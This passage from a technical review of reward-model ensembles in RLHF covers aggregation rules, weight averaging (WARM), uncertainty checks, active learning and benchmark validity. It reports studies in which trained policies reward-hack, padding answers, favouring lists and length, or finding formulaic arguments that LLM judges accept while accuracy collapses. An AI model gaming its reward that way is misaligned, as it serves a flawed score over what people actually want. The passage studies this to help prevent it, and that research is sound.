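This is Coste and colleagues' penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The next table compares the exact formula with the Gaussian one, using the sample variance (dividing by k − 1), as Hahami and colleagues do.

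| β | A, exact | A, Gaussian | B, exact | B, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −7.6 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The two formulas agree for B throughout, and for A while β is large. Once β is under about 0.38, the Gaussian formula gives A a reward below its lowest member score of −1.0, and at β = 0.1 the reward is −7.6. This happens because a Gaussian has no lower limit, and a small β penalises the adversary only lightly for shifting the whole distribution down. At β = 0.1 the shift moves the centre from 1.38 to about −16.5, and the penalty adds back about 9. With the five actual scores, the adversary can at most put all the weight on −1.0. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten in which two members give low scores, and they note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such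 a reward.

### How far the derivation settles the choice

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest giving the adversary's penalty the same weight as the policy's KL penalty, which would remove λ as a separate setting, though they say the two weights need not be equal. This choice has large effects at the KL weights people use. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a KL weight (β) of 0.01, for which the derivation gives a variance weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they found best for best-of-n sampling. At that β, the exact formula gives A −0.98, almost the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for members whose spread is a poor measure of their real uncertainty.

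A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance of its scores. If the scores are Gaussian, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. If the true variance were 1.8, a typical estimate from five members would be off by about 1.3. With few members, the exact formula tends to give too high a reward, and at low β it depends almost entirely on the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles because five scores reveal little about a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. That advice is hard to follow at low β, where the Gaussian formula can produce rewards like −7.6. Keeping the variance weight modest, or never letting the reward drop below the lowest score, would avoid this.

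Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Without an adversary, maximising the reward averaged over the members amounts to scoring each response by its mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging that over the members. This rule replaces both minus signs in the formula with plus signs and gives A about 1.78 at β = 1, above its mean. The argument for pessimism is that training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the adversary is one way of representing this. The paper is purely theoretical, so it cannot show that the derived weight works better than a tuned one. A later section covers experiments that compare the rules during policy training.

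In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) at Apple tested the exact formula on a related problem, combining 5 to 17 rubric criteria for medical answers while training a policy. They standardised each criterion's scores across 16 responses to the same prompt and lowered β from 2 to 0.5 during training. The table gives the scores of a 14-billion-parameter policy, averaged over five training seeds, on HealthBench, a rubric-graded test of 5,000 health questions.

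| Rule across criteria | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Exact formula | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The standard deviations at the end of training range from 0.04 to 0.08, so only the gap to the mean is clear. The variance penalty did as well as the exact formula at 7 billion parameters, but far worse at 3 billion by the end of training (0.023 against 0.154). Montero and colleagues also replaced the judgements on one criterion with random ones, using the 3-billion-parameter policy. The minimum gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for the exact formula. This supports the worry that the minimum lets the noisiest score control the reward, although the noise had no detectable effect on the HealthBench results.

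These findings apply only partly to ensembles. Rubric criteria measure different things, so a low score on one may show that an answer is incomplete. Ensemble members all estimate the same thing, so when they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

All of the rules so far need every member's score for every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid that cost by averaging the members' weights. WARM stands for weight averaged reward models, and the procedure has three steps:

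1. Start every member from the same pretrained and fine-tuned language model, with a scoring head that has already been trained on its own while the rest of the network stayed fixed.
2. Train M reward models on the same comparisons, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate. The starting points may also be different checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run.
3. Average each weight over the M models and use the resulting network as the reward model.

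Scoring a response then takes one pass through one network, however large M is. Training still costs M runs.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that performs much worse than either. Suppose that one network's first hidden unit responds to factual errors and its second to politeness, while the other network has these units swapped. Both can compute the same score, but in their average each unit responds to a blend of errors and politeness. Fine-tuning both networks from the same pretrained model prevents this because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange the units. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity, which means that when two networks' weights are averaged in any proportions, the resulting accuracy is at least as high as the average of their accuracies in the same proportions. If two members pick the preferred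 response 76% and 74% of the time, an equal average of their weights should do so at least 75% of the time. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models. They note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random initialization.

The idea of mixing weights came from work on other kinds of model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) mixed the weights of an image classifier before and after fine-tuning, and some mixtures were more accurate than either version. *Rewarded soups* (2023) mixed the weights of policies trained on different rewards.

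If the members' weights φ_i lie close to their average φ̄, each member's score is roughly

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φ_i − φ̄),

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄. The differences φ_i − φ̄ sum to zero, so averaging this over the members leaves r(φ̄). The merged model's score is therefore close to the mean of the members' scores, and for response A it would be around 1.38. WARM is thus a cheap approximation to the mean, and it makes much the same bet about A.

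Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the members' weights also works better than averaging their scores when some labels are wrong. In their simplified two-layer model, each training run learns a given feature with some probability p. Averaging scores scales that feature's contribution by p. Averaging weights scales it by p², because the feature layer and the head are both averaged and each contributes a factor of p. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution under both methods, but one that a fifth of the runs learn is scaled by 0.2 when scores are averaged and by 0.04 when weights are. Features that help a model memorise a mislabelled pair tend to vary from run to run, so weight averaging should suppress them.

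To test this, the team swapped 25% of the training labels and merged two reward models. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than averaging the two models' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies. The gain in accuracy was small, with all the models in the plotted example scoring about 71% to 72%.

### WARM's results and what merging gives up

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the training comparisons and later judged the results. In best-of-n sampling, summaries that WARM selected beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Ramé and colleagues then trained policies with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. The policy trained against a merger of six reward models won 99.8% of comparisons with its starting model and 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single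 reward model.

A separate, larger reward model scored the policies to check for reward hacking. Its scores eventually collapsed whichever reward model the policy was trained against, but they collapsed later with WARM. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak score, perhaps because the four extra models were individually less accurate.

These results are good evidence that a merged model beats a single one in this setting, but weaker evidence about how WARM compares with an ordinary ensemble. The team could average the scores of only two models, so the fair comparison is with a merger of two, which reached higher check scores during policy training. PaLM-L both judged the outputs and supplied the training labels, so the win rates measure agreement with PaLM-L and may not carry over to people. Google has since used the method in a released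 model, Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among its reinforcement learning rewards.

Merging requires members with the same architecture and pretraining, which rules out the more robust ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues built from different pretraining seeds. A merged model also inherits any bias its members share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all judge summaries mainly by length.

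Like Fu and Xue's merged network, WARM gives no measure of disagreement. It scores A at about 1.4 and B at about 1.2, and you can't tell from those scores that one member rated A at −1.0. The minimum, the variance penalty and the adversarial formula all need the separate scores, as does any system that sends doubtful responses to a person for labelling. A team can keep the original members on disk and run them on a sample of responses, but to penalise disagreement throughout training it has to run every member on every response.

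## Checking an ensemble and choosing what to label next

An ensemble is useful if its combined score picks the response that people prefer and its spread is wide where that score is wrong. A team can check both on comparisons that no member trained on before running PPO. The team can then use the spread to choose which comparisons to label next.

### Four checks on ten pairs

This example uses ten made-up pairs of responses, six from the same source as the training data and four from a different one. For each pair, the gap is the ensemble's mean score for the response a person chose minus its mean score for the other. To decide whether the ensemble is confident, *RewardUQ* draws an interval around each response's mean score, extending β times that response's spread in each direction. The two intervals are separate only if the size of the gap is larger than the margin, which is β times the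 sum of the two spreads. If β is 2 and the spreads are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 1.0.

| Pair | Source | Gap | Probability of the person's choice | Margin | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.0 | Confident, right |
| 2 | Familiar | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.2 | Confident, right |
| 3 | Familiar | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.4 | Confident, right |
| 4 | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.6 | Confident, right |
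| 5 | Familiar | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Unsure, right |
| 6 | Familiar | −0.4 | 0.40 | 1.2 | Unsure, wrong |
| 7 | New | 2.2 | 0.90 | 3.0 | Unsure, right |
| 8 | New | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.8 | Unsure, right |
| 9 | New | −0.85 | 0.30 | 2.0 | Unsure, wrong |
| 10 | New | −2.2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | Confident, wrong |

Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap, here 7 out of 10. It is 83% on the familiar pairs and 50% on the new ones. The average margin is about twice as wide on the new pairs, as it should be. Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, because the standard error of the accuracy is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 1.4 points.

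The usefulness of the second accuracy figure depends on how the new pairs differ from the old. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and also tested them on summaries of news articles. Their largest model was right 64.8% of the time on Reddit and 65.9% on news, so a change of topic alone was a mild test. PPO causes a harder shift, towards responses that the reward model overrates, so a better set of new pairs would include responses from a partly optimised policy.

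Calibration is agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, group the pairs by the probability that the ensemble gives to the response it favours. In the example, it gives 90% in five pairs and is right in four of them (80%). It gives 70% in three and is right in two (67%), and it gives 60% in two and is right in one (50%). The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

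0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The ensemble is overconfident in every group. *RewardUQ* gets the same figure by counting each pair in both orders. If every pair were listed only with the chosen response first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every group and the error would be 0.36.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful model, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair is useless but has an error of zero. The error also measures only the ensemble's combined prediction, so it doesn't show whether the spread of its members' predictions is useful.

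The shares of confident judgements do test the spread. In the example, 40% of judgements are confident and right, and 10% are confident and wrong. Pair 10 is the dangerous kind, because nothing in the ensemble's output warns of the mistake. Pair 9 is also wrong, but its wide margin would let a cautious rule discount it. *RewardUQ* combines the shares in a ranking score. With T right and F wrong judgements, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

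CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T) = 4/7.6 − 1/4.4 = 0.30.

The weight of 0.2 is a compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding well-placed confidence. With a weight of 0, an ensemble that is confident in 40% of its right judgements and 20% of its wrong ones would tie with one that is confident in 70% and 50%, so the two shares are also worth reporting separately.

An ensemble that confidently disagrees with a label isn't always mistaken. If 90% of people prefer one response, a single label will favour the other one time in ten. Collecting several labels per pair, or using pairs in which one answer is verifiably wrong, reduces this problem.

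*RewardUQ* also checks the ends of the intervals. Adding the margin to the gap gives the highest plausible preference probability, and subtracting it gives the lowest. For pair 1 these are 0.96 and 0.77. The bound error grows only when the observed frequency falls outside these limits, so an ensemble with very wide margins can easily get a low error without being confident about any pair.

Held-out data can also set the width of the intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this for its single model, which outputs quantiles of the reward. For each held-out response, it counts how many neighbouring quantile bands it needs to cover the observed reward. It then uses the smallest number of bands that covers the reward for a chosen share of those responses, such as 90%. This method needs a numerical reward for each held-out response, not just a comparison. The coverage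 guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as the policy changes.

### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, applied these checks to four designs: small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout masks and the Bayesian linear head. The ETH Zurich team built them on two families of starting models. The Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) are general language models. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models (0.6 to 8 billion) are Qwen3 models already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs.

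The team searched for good settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. Among the settings with a calibration error below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01, it chose those with the highest ranking score. It also trained each model on two other datasets, Skywork's with about 77,000 pairs and Tulu 3's with about 273,000. It ran the final test on RewardBench, a widely used set of pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

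No design was best in every setting. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model often mattered more than the design. The small heads and the Bayesian head both read a frozen network, and on plain Qwen3 they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which also train the network itself. Both kinds of head did much better when they started from a Skywork model. Most earlier studies started from general models, so the team suggests that those studies could have got better results with little extra effort.

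Some of this advantage may be specific to RewardBench. A later comparison of reward models from many developers found signs that some were tuned to do well on that benchmark, although it did not single out Skywork. The ranking of designs also depends on β, which sets the margin and so affects which judgements count as confident. The team set β to 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

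Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident right judgements rose faster than the share of confident wrong ones fell. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, but the more certain ones were slightly overconfident. Calibration differed little between the designs, with errors mostly below 0.10. However, bound error rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, perhaps because of overfitting.

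*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policies, because PPO's settings would have made it hard to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its results therefore show how well each design flags errors on fixed responses, but not on responses that a policy has learned to write because they score highly.

### Using disagreement to choose comparisons

Human comparisons are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 of them, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by labelling only the pairs that are expected to improve the reward model most.

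Suppose that five members predict how often people will choose A over B for two unlabelled pairs:

Pair P: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
Pair Q: 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1

The predictions for both pairs average 0.5, so a rule that labels the pairs closest to 50% ranks them equally. For pair P, every member predicts that people are evenly split, so another label would add little. For pair Q, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a label would be evidence for some members' predictions and against others'. The usual rule therefore labels the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most across members. This rule doesn't need centred scores, because each member's arbitrary constant cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other.

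Christiano and colleagues used this rule for simulated robots and Atari games, and Gleave and Irving count it as helping in about three quarters of those tasks. Gleave and Irving then tried it on language, using Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries with the labels hidden. At each step the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Each ensemble member was a full copy of a 417-million-parameter model with a new final layer and its own resampled data. Over five training seeds, the rule based on disagreement did not significantly beat random choice. Neither did choosing pairs with a predicted preference close to 50%, or choosing the pair that a randomly drawn member scored highest.

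The cause could have been the selection rule or the spread itself. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it to label the data, so that they knew the true probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. The researchers suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, but they did not pretrain several models to test this.

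### Positive results, and what differs

Dwaracherla and colleagues got a much better result with ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses and the system chose two to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice. The system used double Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. Draw one head at random and take the response that it scores highest.
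2. Draw another head and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both heads pick the same response, redraw the second head, up to 30 times. If they still agree, choose the second response at random.

Both responses then have some chance of being the best, so few labels go to comparing bad answers. The researchers judged the reward model by best-of-100 sampling. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. Choosing the pair with the most variable predictions worked well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor.

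The heads' disagreement seems to have mattered, since double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than the best single-model method, which favoured high-scoring responses. The single model and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting two labels together. If a reward model is unsure about a type of answer, one label should change its prediction for a similar pair. Testing predictions of two labels together measures this effect, which ordinary accuracy and calibration miss.

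Asghari and colleagues' system generates 16 responses per prompt and selects for labelling the pair on which its 100 heads vary most. One example prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about water intake. The heads varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral." Only a label on the second pair would help the reward model learn which answer is right. The system's tenfold saving in labels came only partly from its heads. The paper also projects a gain of 1,000 times at a million labels, but this extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond the data. It puts the gains in earlier active learning studies at two to five times.

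The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Gleave and Irving | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs available at each choice | 16 existing pairs | 4,950, from 100 new responses | 120, from 16 new responses |
| Source of labels | People | Simulator | Simulator |
| Members | Full copies of one pretrained model | 10 heads on a frozen network | 100 heads on a network that keeps training |
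| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate with best-of-100 | Win rate of the trained policy |

A shared pretrained model cannot fully explain the negative result, because the heads in the later studies also share a network. But those heads differ from the earlier ones in having hidden layers and a design that preserves the effect of their random initialization.

The choice of pairs probably matters as well. New responses offer more contrast than a fixed pool, and Gleave and Irving warned that their pool might understate the benefit. The measures also differ. To win at best-of-100, a reward model must rank the top few responses correctly, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those responses. Accuracy on held-out pairs counts mistakes about mediocre responses just as heavily.

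The simulators are another reason for caution. Their answers are noisy, but the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward models assume. In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, asking twice about the same pair gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results. None of the three studies separates these factors. The most useful next experiment would apply the same selection rules to new responses labelled by people.

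### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

A team that doesn't want to build its own test set can use a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of its tests, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The final score averages six domains:

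- factuality, where the bad responses contain errors
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u"
- mathematics
- safety, which covers when to refuse a request
- focus, where the bad responses drift from the question
- ties, where several answers are equally right.

For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the ties test checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the differences among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" well above "green" would train the policy to give less varied answers, even though both are correct.

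The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven tasks was 0.87.

The results for PPO were different. The team trained policies from the same Tulu model against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These were built on a different model from the policy's, such as Llama Instruct, and the gap remained when the team lowered the KL weight. Results also fell when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward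 model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Choosing among 16 responses from an unchanged policy closely resembles the benchmark's task. PPO keeps moving the policy towards responses that no benchmark contains, which probably explains much of the difference. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the variance of a reward model's scores matters. If the reward model ranks a policy's responses correctly but scores them all nearly the same, PPO has little to learn from.

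Earlier work had already questioned whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between the two. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores track quality overall, but that a higher score did not necessarily give a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

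*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. It compared two generative reward models that were right on 87.9% and 88.5% of pairs drawn from RewardBench 2, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly more accurate model collapsed, while the other kept improving on outside tests.

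The two reward models differed in the reasons they wrote. A reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy can then earn reward by adding bullet points. Using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Lai and colleagues found that 36.7% of the worse model's correct choices on RewardBench 2 rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of the better model's. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy on this benchmark correlated with policy quality at 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to 0.92. That figure may be too high, because the sample was small and included models the team had trained to give sound reasons. The check also requires written reasons, which an ensemble of ordinary scoring models does not produce.

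Benchmarks for individual users' preferences have the same problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark score and by how well the policies trained on them with PPO performed. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. A benchmark can rule out weak reward models, but a correlation of 0.37 is too low for choosing between similar ones, which requires short training runs with the actual policy.

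## What happens when a policy is trained against an ensemble

In late 2023, two groups trained policies against ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ways of combining the models' scores practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but have no effect on several kinds of it.

### Small reward models and a synthetic judge

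Coste and colleagues recreated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better one. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labelers disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in their fine-tuning seed. They repeated the experiment with reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

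For best-of-n sampling, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. There was no overoptimisation when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalised their variance. When it used the mean, the gold score rose and then fell if the labels were noisy.

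Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has an arbitrary zero. The win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single reward model's choice 57.8% of the time when the ensemble used the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rates were 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.

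The rules differed more under PPO, which ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in gold score. Stopping it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended with a clearly lower gold score. With noisy labels and ensemble members of 7 million parameters, policies trained against the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with single-model policies, against 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. The standard deviations are about 3.5 points, so the minimum and the variance penalty are indistinguishable in these results.

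Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. *POETS*, which uses ensembles of policies, found that gains diminished beyond eight members. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL weight of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling removes the need to stop training early, but one setting is weak evidence for such a general claim.

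The policies' sample answers are less reassuring than their scores. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on one reward model padded its answer with near-identical sentences calling the airport a major hub. The policies trained on the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves less, but one put the same airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles away. Reward models this small probably can't detect a wrong distance. The variance-penalty policy still repeated itself elsewhere, using "quickly and easily" four times in one short answer about cloud computing.

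### Human labels and different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for three tasks. The labels were pairwise comparisons for summarising Reddit posts and for replying as a helpful assistant. For summarising news articles accurately, they trained the reward model to judge whether one text follows from another. Each task had the 25 reward models per size described earlier, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds.

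On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet they often gave their highest scores to different responses. Two models with the same pretraining seed gave the highest score to the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining seeds.

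The reward models also gave the chosen summaries different scores. The model that chose the summaries scored them 2.21 points above an average summary, compared with 1.96 for models that shared its pretraining seed and 1.68 for models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore depended on that model's pretraining and fine-tuning. Checking the scores with a model that had the same pretraining would have revealed less than half of this excess.

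The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the response selected by best-of-n sampling above one from the starting policy. The results are for ensembles of five using the mean rule, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of each member | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
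| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Using different pretraining seeds helped in every row. The differences became much larger under PPO when the reward models in the ensemble were small and the KL penalty was weak. For dialogue, policies were trained against a single 220-million-parameter reward model, an ensemble with one pretraining seed, or an ensemble with five. At a KL weight of 0.1, the larger model gave all three nearly the same score, from 1.43 to 1.51. At a weight of 0.025, the scores were −0.35 for the single reward model, 0.04 for the ensemble with one pretraining seed and 1.22 for the ensemble with five.

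Pretraining diversity did not always stop the policy's score from falling when the KL weight was lowered. On Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score of the policy trained against the most diverse ensemble from −0.37 to −0.82, while the single-model policy's score fell further, from −0.40 to −1.78. On news summaries, both kinds of ensemble gave only small improvements.

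The larger T5 model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it might share their mistakes. PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, therefore also judged the policies built with 3-billion-parameter reward models. It too preferred the output of policies trained against ensembles to that of policies trained against single models, but it detected more reward hacking than the T5 model did.

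### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked simple properties of the policies' output during PPO to find out what the ensembles missed. Each ensemble averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds.

| Task | What the policy learned to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answer with lists about half the time | About 8% of both preferred and rejected training responses were lists |
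| Reddit summaries | Write summaries twice as long, with copied passages twice as long | Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones |
| News summaries | Write shorter summaries with fewer numbers | A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong |

Policies trained against individual members developed the same habits, so averaging the members could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but can underestimate it far from the data. If five members have each learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, all five may give a high score to one that is three times as long, and the small spread in their scores would understate the uncertainty.

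Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u of its own, with all the parts independent. For k members,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k
expected variance between members = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k.

The shared part is missing from the second line, so disagreement carries no information about it. If both variances are 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2. Five members reduce this to 1.2 and a hundred to 1.01, but no number of members can bring it below 1. In terms of the correlation ρ between two members' errors, the ensemble is worth

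k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent members. Here ρ is 0.5, so five members are worth 1.67 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four existing reward models was worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any error in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

The ensemble members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives a response a score of 2.0. The true quality might be 2.0, or it might be 0.5, with every member scoring it 1.5 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a new human label or a verified answer.

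Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove a similar result for the trained policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They compare a policy optimised against the mean of k reward models with one optimised against the average of all reward models the training procedure could produce. The difference in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the average over all possible reward models is biased, adding members to the ensemble brings the policy closer to one with that bias, and a weak KL penalty magnifies the effect. For example, if all members overrate list answers by 0.5 and the KL weight is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of choosing a list over an equally good paragraph rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

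Models from different families can also make the same errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics by asking language models whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes" from four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first but later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found formulaic arguments that most of the judges accepted.

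These judges were general language models with no training on preferences, and a shared bias towards yes may be worse in them than in ordinary reward models. Still, the remedy, which was to give the judge some of the true answers, matches Afrin and Shihab's argument for outside evidence. In runs where the policy was its own only judge, providing true answers for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and providing them for 1% largely prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

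### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The labels probably explain much of the difference. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and measured true quality. If it favoured long answers, the ensemble members learned to favour them too, and this counted as correct. The only errors added to the labels were random flips, which do not consistently favour lists, length or any other feature. Human comparisons can consistently favour such features, and Eisenstein and colleagues looked for this directly.

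The choice of members, by contrast, put Coste and colleagues' ensembles at a disadvantage. The members all shared one pretrained network, and ensembles of this kind were less robust in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. If both studies had used the same judge and labels, Coste and colleagues' ensembles should have done worse, so the easier test must have outweighed this disadvantage.

The policies also trained for different lengths of time. Coste and colleagues usually stopped PPO after 3,000 steps and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence during each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on the pairwise tasks, with separate runs for each KL weight and a learning rate five times as high. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence. It may therefore not have found all the errors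 it could exploit. Coste and colleagues' 10,000-step run partly addresses this concern, but it was still scored by the same model that had supplied the labels.

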